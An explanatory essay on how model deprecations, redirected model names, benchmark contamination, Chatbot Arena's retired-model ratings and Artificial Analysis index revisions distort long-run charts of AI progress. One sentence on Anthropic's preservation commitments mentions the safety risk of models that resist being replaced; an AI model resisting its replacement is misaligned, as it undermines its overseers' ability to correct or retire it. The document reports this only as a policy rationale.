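Longer tasks help measure more capable models, but they can't improve the estimates for GPT-3.5 and earlier models, which already fail almost every task of more than a minute. GPT-4's horizon will also still depend on tasks of seconds and minutes. Longer tasks therefore mainly affect the recent end of the trend, where difficulty may not increase with length as it did before. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between length and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond a day. If the new tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, recent horizons will jump while the old ones stay fixed, and the measured doubling time will shorten even if the pace of progress has not changed.

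## Models withdrawn by their developers and what can still be tested

METR has a GPT-4 result on its new suite only because it ran the model before OpenAI withdrew it. Its announcement of the suite gave time horizons on both the old and new tests for seven models, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. It will be harder to compare results across the next change of tests because, on the developers' current schedules, all seven models will have been withdrawn by 22 January 2027, about a year after the revision.

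Whether a new benchmark can reach an old model depends on what the developer did with it.

| Kind of older model | Examples | What a new benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn commercial model | GPT-4, Claude 2 | Nothing, unless the developer grants special access |
| Commercial name that now leads to another model | gemini-2.5-pro | The newer model, under the old name |
| Model never released | Gopher, GLaM | Nothing, so the developer's published scores are all there is |
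| Open-weight model | GPT-2, OPT-1.3B | The old model itself, if it can take the test |

### How long commercial models stay available

Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the developer's computers. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. Google sets no fixed minimum. Its *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which models might be retired, and the company announces the exact dates later.

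The table below sets the withdrawal dates against the release dates. Most of OpenAI's come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | Release | End of API access | Notice | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 6 months | 36 months |
| GPT-4, second version | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 40 months |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 21 July 2025 | 6 months | 24 months |
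| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 6 months | 22 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 11 weeks | 16 months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 2 months | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 weeks | 2 months |

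Anthropic's leading models used to stay available for about two years and now stay available for little more than one. OpenAI has given less notice than its policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027.

Two models in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are the anchors of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After 11 December 2026, neither will be available through its developer's ordinary API. Epoch AI can still use later models to place new benchmarks on the scale, but it will have no easy way to test the anchors on those benchmarks.

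A benchmark published today can test only fairly recent models. On 5 December 2026, the oldest Claude model on Anthropic's ordinary API was Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, but after that model is withdrawn in January 2027, its oldest general-purpose model will apparently be GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

New users can lose access to a model well before it is shut down. OpenAI closed the first version of GPT-4 to new users in January 2024, more than two years before its shutdown. Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retiring a model. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

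A model sometimes remains available through another service after its developer withdraws it. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 23 August 2026 as the end of existing customers' access to Claude 3 Haiku, four months after Anthropic's own date. Access through another service can also end sooner. Microsoft scheduled the first GPT-4 to leave its cloud service in June 2025, nine months before OpenAI withdrew it. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for OpenAI's paying users until June 2026, but a chat window is poorly suited to running thousands of test questions. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

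Developers can also withdraw the models they recommend as replacements. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 and the early GPT-3.5 models in January 2024, its recommended replacements included davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It scheduled both to shut down on 28 September 2026.

### Old names, new models

A request to a retired Claude model returns an error, so the evaluator knows something is wrong. Google often redirects requests for its retired models to newer ones. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December 2026. Google released gemini-2.5-pro in June 2025 and gemini-3.8-flash in September 2026. An evaluator who requested gemini-2.5-pro for a new benchmark today and plotted the score at that model's release date would place it more than 14 months too early.

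When an old model's name now leads to a newer model, testing under that name usually makes progress look slower, because the replacement is usually stronger. Suppose a model from two years ago would score 100 on a new test and today's best model scores 130, a gain of 15 points a year. If the old name now leads to a model that scores 120, the measured gain is 5 points a year.

A model name that includes a date can still be redirected to a different model. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 in April 2025, and from 6 May it directed that name to the version released that day. In June it redirected the names of both preview versions to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has also redirected model names, though less often. In 2023 it announced that the names of the original GPT-3 models, including davinci, would switch to new models the following January. Evaluators who record the date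 of every run can check later which model they tested.

### Why a model that still runs can be hard to test

Open-weight models avoid both problems, because anyone with enough computing power and a copy of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can run the model indefinitely. OPT-1.3B, the model with the very wide interval in Epoch AI's analysis, is open-weight, so a few well-chosen easy tests could narrow that interval considerably.

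Even when an old model can still be run, it can be hard to test. GPT-2 can read only about 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so METR entered zeros for it on the longer tasks. Those zeros are probably right, but they don't show how far short the model falls. Models from before about 2023 also weren't trained to call tools. An evaluator can describe the tools in plain text and interpret the replies, but the score then depends partly on how well this workaround works.

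*ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source agent programs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, using an older model, GPT-4o, in every case. Only 52 bugs were fixed by all five programs. The best program missed 37 of the bugs that at least one program had fixed, and the others missed between 65 and 82, so the best and worst differed by 45 bugs, or 15 percentage points. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o with just one of these programs could have made it look much stronger or weaker than a rival model.

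The evidence is mixed on whether better software helps weak models more, so an analyst can't assume the direction of the error. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a set of computer-use tasks, adding a program that plans and checks its own steps roughly doubled the success rate of the weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest level. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three programs each on questions that require research and tool use. Stronger models were predicted to depend less on the program, but the largest effect, 28 percentage points, was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. All five models were recent, so the experiment can't show how GPT-4 would have performed, but its results are a reason not to apply one standard correction to every old model.

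Evaluators can't always use identical settings for every generation of models either. They have often fixed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default temperature, so evaluators can't test them with the settings of an old run that used a different one.

### Answers that newer models may have seen

A model whose training ended in 2022 cannot have learned the answers to a benchmark written in 2025. A newer model might have, if the questions or close copies of them were in its training data. Comparing the two on that benchmark would then exaggerate progress.

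There is evidence that both older and newer models saw benchmark questions in training. The survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites work by Li and Flanigan, who allowed for the difficulty of each test and found that OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks that predated them. It also cites research that found no consistent drop in performance on newer programming tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that recent models, before any fine-tuning, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were absent from their prompts. This proves that the models had been exposed to the benchmarks, but not how much that exposure raised their scores.

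A model can also score higher because it has practised a type of question, even if it has never seen the actual test. One remedy, called train-before-test, trains every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the choice of practice material can substantially change the results, and that many reasoning tests have no official practice set. The paper proposes a method that needs no separate training set, but the evaluator must still be able to train the model. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, so this remedy will then be usable mainly on open-weight models.

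### Testing early, keeping answers and choosing reference models

The simplest precaution is to test a model before it is withdrawn. Six months' notice is ample, but the two weeks Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon is barely enough for a single METR evaluation. An evaluator would do best to choose tests on which the model scores somewhere in the middle. Testing before withdrawal still cannot provide scores on benchmarks created later.

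Evaluators can also store each model's full answers, not just whether they were right. If someone later finds a mistake in the answer key, or the scoring rule changes, the evaluator can mark the old answers again. This would help with a benchmark like FrontierMath, whose first version had many faulty problems. It does not help when the questions change, as some of METR's did in January 2026.

The answers also need to be stored somewhere they will remain available. OpenAI's evaluation platform became read-only in the autumn of 2026 and was due to shut down on 30 November, so anyone who had kept results only there needed to move them.

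As a more lasting solution, an evaluator could keep a fixed group of open-weight models, from very weak to fairly strong, and run them all on every new version of a test. Any change in a model's score would come from the test, the software or chance, because the weights would be the same.

Open-weight models would be imperfect substitutes for commercial models, which may react differently to the same change in testing. For example, METR's change of software lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and no one could have predicted both results from a reference group of other models. Open-weight models also cannot replace missing record-holders, because none of the six models that led Epoch AI's trend before April 2024 has open weights.

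### Preserved weights and access for researchers

A developer can withdraw a model from sale without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the loss of research on past models, some users' attachment to them, safety risks from models that resist being replaced, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a record, but these interviews give evaluators no new scores.

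Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* called these steps better than anything he had seen from other AI labs, but also asked for practical ways to preserve access. Anthropic did not commit to any, and said only that it was exploring whether to keep selected models available to the public after retirement. It cited the cost of serving models, which rises roughly in proportion to their number.

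That reason applies less to evaluators than to a public service, because a benchmark run might need a model for a few days rather than at all hours. Anthropic could load an old model once a year, let outside evaluators run a batch of new tests, and shut it down again. This would take staff time, and old weights may need work before they run on newer hardware, but it would cost far less than keeping every model permanently available. Neither Anthropic's commitments nor its retirement policy offers this.

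Anthropic has since made one exception. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company will keep Claude 3 Opus available to paying users of its chat service after the model's retirement in January 2026, and on the API by request. Anthropic intends to grant those requests liberally, so an outside evaluator has a good chance of getting access. None of Epoch AI's five other early record-holders has a stated way for outside testers to regain access. Anthropic made no commitment to do the same for other models, and Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 remain unavailable on its ordinary API.

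The retirement policies of OpenAI and Google contain no comparable promise to preserve weights. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity case by case through its sales team, and Google Cloud describes its retired models as permanently deactivated. Either company may still have the weights, but evaluators have no right to use them.

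## Chatbot Arena and the ratings of retired models

A model that drops out of Epoch AI's index or METR's task suite usually has no score on the newer scale. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a retired model can keep its rating, but it gets no new votes, whether its developer shut it down or Arena dropped it. Its record ends in 2023 or 2024, while the visitors, their questions and the competing models keep changing.

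### From votes to ratings

Visitors who compare two anonymous answers can also vote for a tie or "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To turn the votes into ratings, the Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Each model has a positive strength. A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The published rating is the logarithm of the strength, scaled so that every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400.

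Two models can be rated on the same scale even if visitors never compare them directly. Suppose visitors preferred B to A in 64% of votes and, after the Arena retired A, preferred C to B in 64%. C is then 200 points above A and should win 76% of votes against it. Chains of comparisons like this connect the models of 2023 with those of 2026, much as linking models connect old and new benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

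A retired model's rating can have a small standard error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the Arena, puts it at about 347/√n points for n votes between evenly matched models, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. But the formula covers only chance in the votes, and it assumes that a vote from 2023 measures the same thing as a vote from today.

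As on Epoch AI's index, a retired model's rating can also change without new results for that model. Suppose retired model A was compared with model B. If newer votes raise B's rating, A's rating rises too, because A's old results against B now count as results against a stronger opponent.

The Arena's scale, like Epoch AI's, has no natural zero, so the Arena has to anchor it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Arena did so by giving one open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles in early 2025, and Mixtral 8x7B is not on their list of the public models they encountered, so it had probably stopped getting votes by then. Within a single fit, anchoring to a retired model doesn't affect a trend's slope, because the anchor shifts every rating by the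 same amount.

### How many models stopped getting votes

Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models over the period from January 2024 to April 2025. The Arena's code listed 47 of them as deprecated. They found 205 that hardly appeared in battles any more, and they call these "silently deprecated" because the Arena had cut their sampling to nearly zero without telling the developers. They counted a model as inactive if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but they don't give the unit of that average.

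Removal affected 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. With about 120 open models and about 120 proprietary ones, the gap of 8 or 9 percentage points between them could plausibly be due to chance.

The count of 205 seems to include some models from the official list. The paper says 64% of the silently deprecated models were open, which would be 131 of the 205. But the audit covered only 124 open models (83 open-weight and 41 fully open-source). The paper's percentages are consistent if about 38 of the 205 were officially listed and about 167 were not. Unlisted removals would still outnumber listed ones by more than three to one. Official listing was also much more uneven than removal. The list covered about 30% of proprietary models but only 2.4% of open-weight ones.

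Several of the auditors work at Cohere, which enters open-weight models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles.

A model can become inactive without anyone deciding to retire it. The Arena receives a limited number of votes a day, and at the time gave extra battles to new models and to the top ten. Unreleased models in private testing also took a share. On 28 February 2025, a day after its release, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the auditors sampled. Claude 3 Opus, which had set a record on Epoch AI's index a year earlier, never had a daily share above 1.7%.

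The Arena's published rule allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two more recent models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that nobody outside the Arena can check how it applied this rule. The "and/or" leaves open whether one condition is enough. The rule doesn't define a series or say how large a lead makes a model strictly better. Prices change and differ between hosting companies, and visitors to the Arena use many models free of charge. Singh and colleagues also found inactive models that did not meet the stated conditions.

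The second condition matters more for a trend than the first because it removes weak models, and dropping them from the data could flatten the average. Keeping their old ratings avoids that problem, as long as the ratings are still accurate.

### A ranking that changes when one model leaves

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to show how the ratings might go wrong. Four invented models meet in 2,000 battles on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles are mostly Task 1, and the rest shift towards Task 2. In one version all four models stay to the end, and in the other the Arena withdraws model D halfway. The table gives the win rates the researchers set for the first model in each pair, with a tie counted as half a win.

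| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

In the simulation, D is the weakest model on Task 1 and the second strongest on Task 2. If D is withdrawn halfway, its rating is based almost entirely on Task 1. B and C benefit because they keep their early wins against D and avoid the later losses. Withdrawing D moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up.

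A simplified calculation with the same win rates shows the size of the effect. The first half is all Task 1, the second half is all Task 2, and every available pair has the same number of battles. If all four models stay throughout, they rank A, B, D, C, and D's rating is about 35 points below the average of the other three. If D is withdrawn, they rank B, A, C, D, and D's rating is about 175 points below that average.

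D loses 140 points, far more than chance could explain. The swap between A and B could be due to chance, because they are only 9 points apart when all four models stay, and in a run of 2,000 battles chance alone would reverse them about a quarter of the time.

The auditors treat the ranking from the full record as the true one. Someone choosing a model for today's tasks might prefer a ranking from Task 2 alone, which would be A, D, B, C. The full record ranks B above D, even though D now wins 80% of their battles. Old votes can therefore distort the rankings of active models too, but those models keep getting new votes, which gradually outweigh the old ones.

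### Why the models must form one network

The second simulation tests how the choice of pairings affects the rankings. Singh and colleagues gave seven models true ratings between 1,000 and 1,450 and drew the winners of 2,000 battles at random from the win rates those ratings imply. The fitted ratings put the models in the correct order when every model could face every other, but misordered the four weakest when restricted pairings left the network of battles sparse or broken.

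Chatbot Arena votes can't place two groups of models on a common scale if no votes compare models across the groups. Benchmark results without overlap have the same problem. If models from 2023 and 2026 had been compared only with others from the same year, the votes would be equally consistent with a 300-point improvement in AI and no improvement at all.

A few battles between the groups may not be enough. A 1957 result shows that a unique, finite set of ratings exists only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. If the newer models won every vote against the older ones, the best-fitting rating gap would be infinite. Even with some wins on both sides, a vote between models 400 points apart carries only a third as much information as a vote between equals. An evaluator therefore learns more from several matches linking models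 of similar strength than from one direct match between a 2023 model and the current leader.

The auditors say only that the real network could split, and the simulation doesn't show that it has. The public voting record makes a split unlikely for the early years. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Of the 8,256 possible pairs, 2,650 had at least 50 non-tied votes, so the average model had 41 opponents with that many votes. The record ends about seven months before the weeks in which the audit counted inactive models, so later links between models could be weaker.

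Ratings can misstate the gap between two models even when votes connect them, directly or through other models. Bakshi and colleagues found that in votes between different versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times what the ratings implied. For models of different generations from the same developer, the factor was 1.12. They attribute this to similar models differing in only a few details, which makes it easier for voters to see which is better. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The direct votes put them 105 rating points apart, while the indirect ones put them 73 apart.

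A 100-point rise on a chart from one version to the next therefore understates how often people would choose the new version over the old one. The rise implies 64%, but multiplying it by 1.37 gives about 69%. The order of the leaderboard barely changes when Bakshi and colleagues make this correction.

### Whether old votes have gone out of date

Both simulations use win rates or ratings that the auditors chose, so they show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not that it has distorted Chatbot Arena's. B's drop from winning 90% of its battles against D to winning 20% is much more abrupt than one would expect from a gradual change in the mix of prompts.

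The mix of prompts has changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Mathematics, programming and longer conversations also became more common. The language figures after August 2024 come only from battles involving Cohere's models, but this should matter little because visitors write their first prompt without knowing which models will answer.

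A hypothetical retired model that matched its opponents in English but won only 30% of votes in other languages would win 45% of all votes with the prompts of April 2023 and 41% with those of January 2025. Its rating relative to the same opponents should therefore have fallen by 28 points. That is several times the standard error after 3,000 votes, but only a fifth of what D lost in the simplified calculation. By contrast, the old rating of a model that was unusually good in Russian would be too low.

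People's standards have changed as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes comparing models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting does not fully explain the increase.

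The order of preference was much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month. An average change of more than about 2 percentage points, or 15 rating points, is therefore unlikely over the seven and a half months of data from that year. This is the best available evidence that old comparisons remain usable, and it comes from a period when the mix of prompt languages was changing quickly.

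An average can hide gains by some models and similar losses by others. Chen and colleagues could follow a pair only while the Arena kept showing both models, so they could not test what would have happened to a model after its retirement.

Harsher voting could also narrow the gaps between ratings if the Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 65% of decisive votes, and 15% of all votes are ordinary ties. The measured gap would be 74 points at the 2023 rate of "both are bad" votes and 65 points at the 2024 rate, even though neither the models nor the stronger one's share of decisive votes had changed. Ratings based only on 2023 votes would then exaggerate the gaps between old models relative to the gaps between new ones.

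### LMArena's reply and the current policy

LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, answered the audit in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It disputed several claims, mainly about private testing and the share of open models. It promised to explain more clearly how models are retired from battles and to mark the retired ones. It did not contest the count of 205 or either simulation, and it did not address whether old votes make ratings unreliable.

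LMArena complained that the results of a separate simulation of private testing came from a variance the auditors had picked rather than from activity on the site. The auditors also picked the win rates in the retirement simulations, so the same complaint applies there.

LMArena also argued that the advantage from private testing fades. A developer that tests many versions and publishes the best will tend to publish one whose rating was raised by luck. LMArena estimated this gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. A retired model gets no new votes, so its rating keeps any gain that remains. If private testing has become more common, the ratings would slightly overstate progress.

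The auditors had proposed that the Arena instead wait until ratings have settled and then retire the bottom 30% of models within each of three groups: proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source. This rule would be easy to check and would treat the groups equally. It would help less with measuring long-run trends, because the weakest models are mostly the oldest and would still stop getting votes.

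Arena has become more open about which models it retires but less specific about why. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena promised a public list of models retired from battles on or after 15 June 2025, and Arena still keeps one. But the current policy does not set a threshold of 3,000 votes or a number of newer or cheaper models. Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives the reasons described earlier as examples.

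Arena has also changed how often it shows the models that remain. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a model's chance of appearing rose with its rating and with the uncertainty of that rating, which favoured strong and new models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), the chance is typically the same for every public model, with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading ones. This should slow silent retirement, in which a model stays listed but almost never appears.

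Arena says its ratings remain unbiased however it sets these chances, because it reweights the votes when it calculates them. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to battles that occur less often, partly because deprecated models cannot collect more votes. This corrects for having too few votes but widens the confidence intervals. Reweighting also cannot make up for a lack of votes from a later period. For example, doubling the weight of D's Task 1 battles would not show how D performs on Task 2.

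The gap between old and new voting conditions has since widened. According to LMArena's changelog, the Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary conversation with a single model. These battles have longer and harder prompts, more programming, and no ties. The Arena corrects for two biases it found in these votes, but models it retired before the experiment started in March 2026 have no such votes.

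### Reading a chart of Arena ratings

The simplest mistake is to build the chart from today's leaderboard. A retired model can disappear from the leaderboard as well as from battles, so the chart could have the same gaps as any other index with missing models. Under a policy it has since replaced, LMArena could remove a model one month after the public lost access to it. On 18 June 2026, the Arena removed Meta's Muse Spark from its programming leaderboard, eight weeks after adding it.

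Filling those gaps from archived copies of the leaderboard creates carried-over scores, because the older ratings come from a different fit, perhaps with different weights or a different rule for filtering votes. It is better to recalculate all the ratings together from the votes, which outsiders can do for votes up to August 2024. Under its old policy, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but it now commits only to releasing a fraction of its data.

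A chart of the average model's rating can also mislead. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model drawn from the battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against one drawn from those of May 2023, equivalent to a rise of about 220 points in 15 months. Part of that rise could come from the Arena's choices about which models to show, since withdrawing weak models raises the average even if no developer releases anything better. A frontier trend avoids this problem because it tracks only the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for maximum effect, could change which model ranks first. But two models that close have nearly the same rating, so swapping them would hardly change the trend's slope.

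When the ratings come from a single fit and the trend follows frontier models, they support the claim that people increasingly prefer newer models' answers to the kinds of prompts visitors submit. The errors estimated above are too small to explain a rise of 220 points. But an error of 28 points in the oldest ratings would change that rise by about an eighth, so the chart is weak evidence for a speed-up or slowdown of 10% or 15%. It also does not measure progress on tasks that visitors rarely try or cannot judge.

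The Arena could measure the error directly by returning a few retired open-weight models to battles, collecting 3,000 new votes for each, and comparing ratings based only on those votes with the old ratings. If each old rating was also based on 3,000 votes, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, small enough to detect a drift of 28 points. Neither the audit nor LMArena's reply reports such a test.

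## The Artificial Analysis index, its new versions and its estimated scores

Arena can keep a retired model's rating because all its ratings come from one pool of votes. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average, so unlike Epoch AI's index, it requires every model's result on every test. When Artificial Analysis replaces a test, it has to run the new test on older models, estimate their results, or drop them from the new version, and it has done all three at different times.

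Suppose an old model scores 60 on the index and 85 on a test that counts for 10% of it. If the company replaces that test with one on which the model would score 5, the model's index score falls by 8 points to 52. A stronger model that scores 95 on the old test and 45 on the new one loses only 5 points, so the gap between the two models grows by 3 points.

### Nine versions in eleven months

Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. The table leaves out two small September updates, which changed the AI judges for some tests and how ratings are calculated.

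| Version | Date in 2026 | Removed or replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, and older versions of three other tests | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 |
| 4.1.1 | August | Three AI graders | One newer grader |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
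| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a harder part of CritPt v2 |
| 5.0.1 | November | None | None (CritPt v2 regraded) |

The January version cut the top score from 73 to 50. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2, the new leader, scored 11.5% on CritPt, a set of research problems in physics. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond in September because both were saturated. It also wanted to make the index harder to game. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of version 4.1, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October launch, reports that they make up 60% of version 5.0.

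Harder tests can lower the index's top published score even when models improve. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although OpenAI had meanwhile moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

Scores can also change when the questions stay the same, because other AI models grade many of the answers and those models get retired too. Artificial Analysis replaced two Google models as graders after they were deprecated. For one customer-service test, it chose an open-weight model to play the customer, partly so that the same version would remain available. When it replaced three graders and updated one test in August, it found that most index scores moved by less than a point and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

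### One model, three scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had three different scores on the Artificial Analysis index within about three months. It scored 64.9 on the day of its release, 9 June 2026. A week later, version 4.1 of the index came out, and the model's score fell to 60. Under version 4.3, in September, it was 50.

Fable 5's score fell 15 points because Artificial Analysis changed the questions and their weights. Chance variation can't explain the fall, since the company estimates that it is under 1% between runs. When Fable 5's safety filters flag a request, it passes some of these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks in the June tests. The share may differ on other tests, but any resulting change in the score would still come from the change of tests.

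A chart of each model's score at release would show Fable 5 at 64.9 in June and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 53 in September, a 12-point decline. But on version 4.3 of the index, which has scores for both models, Fable 5.1 scores 3 points higher than Fable 5.

Subtracting a constant from the old scores would not fix such a chart. The table lists five models that have published scores from both before and after the September changes, including two that Artificial Analysis listed in a July report on the frontier.

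| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 (−19%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 (−17%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 (−20%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | −13 (−25%) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 (−38%) |

The weakest model's score fell the most, in both points and percentage terms. The gap between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Fable 5 grew from 18 points to 24, so a trend line from a model at the lower level to one at the higher level would be a third steeper on the newer version, even if the company had rerun every model. Version 5.0 widened some gaps again. According to IT之家, the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points under version 4.3 to 29.

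The differences are much larger over a longer period. In late 2024, when the index was an average of four tests, GPT-4 scored 74 and the top model, OpenAI's o1, scored 90. About a year later, GPT-4 scored 21.5.

### Which older models moved to the new versions

Rerunning models is expensive. Running Fable 5 alone on Humanity's Last Exam, one of ten tests in version 4.0, cost about $2,200. Regrading stored answers is cheaper. In August the company moved all its published scores to version 4.1.1, and in November it regraded every model it had tested on CritPt v2.

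Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its version history which models it reran for each new set of tests. In July 2026, under version 4.1, the company still described who had led the index since late 2022, so it must have had some kind of score for the early leaders.

Version 5.0 left gaps in that record. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, checked 110 models on 2 November, five days after the launch. Of these, 87 had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a version 5.0 score. More may have been scored since. Globaia, which had used the index for a public chart of the AI race, switched to Epoch AI's index that month, explaining that version 5 had scores for only the newest models and could no longer show the race from 2023.

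Running the new tests on a model from 2023 might not reveal much. In AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15% of the index, models work through business projects with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis rates the results by pairwise comparison. To turn each rating into a score, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it scores 0.25. Any model rated below 500 scores zero, as many early models probably would.

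Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for long-run comparisons, which it describes as a single scale for models released years apart. According to IT之家, the index covers the main language models since November 2022 and borrows from Epoch AI's method. On its trends page, Artificial Analysis uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and the Intelligence Index to rank current models. This division is sensible, but the Progress Index still depends on having enough results that link early models to recent ones.

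Datamager had built a similar scale from Artificial Analysis's published results, using archived leaderboards for the older versions. On that scale o1 is fixed at 1,200, GPT-5 scores 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900, so the frontier rises over the same year in which the published top score fell from 69 to 61. Adding a new test never changes existing scores, which also means that a mistake in an early score is never corrected.

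### Estimates in place of measurements

Artificial Analysis published scores for some old models without running all the tests. In a footnote to its review of 2024, it said it had estimated the index from developers' claimed results for certain models that were no longer current or not yet available through an API. The chart marks four of these models, Google's PaLM 2-L, Meta's Llama 65B, Anthropic's Claude 1 and OpenAI's o1.

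This explains only part of the method. The index then consisted of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and HumanEval. PaLM 2-L, Llama 65B and Claude 1 all came out in the first half of 2023, but the GPQA paper did not appear until that November. The models' developers can't have reported GPQA results at launch, so Artificial Analysis must have found at least those results elsewhere or filled them in some other way.

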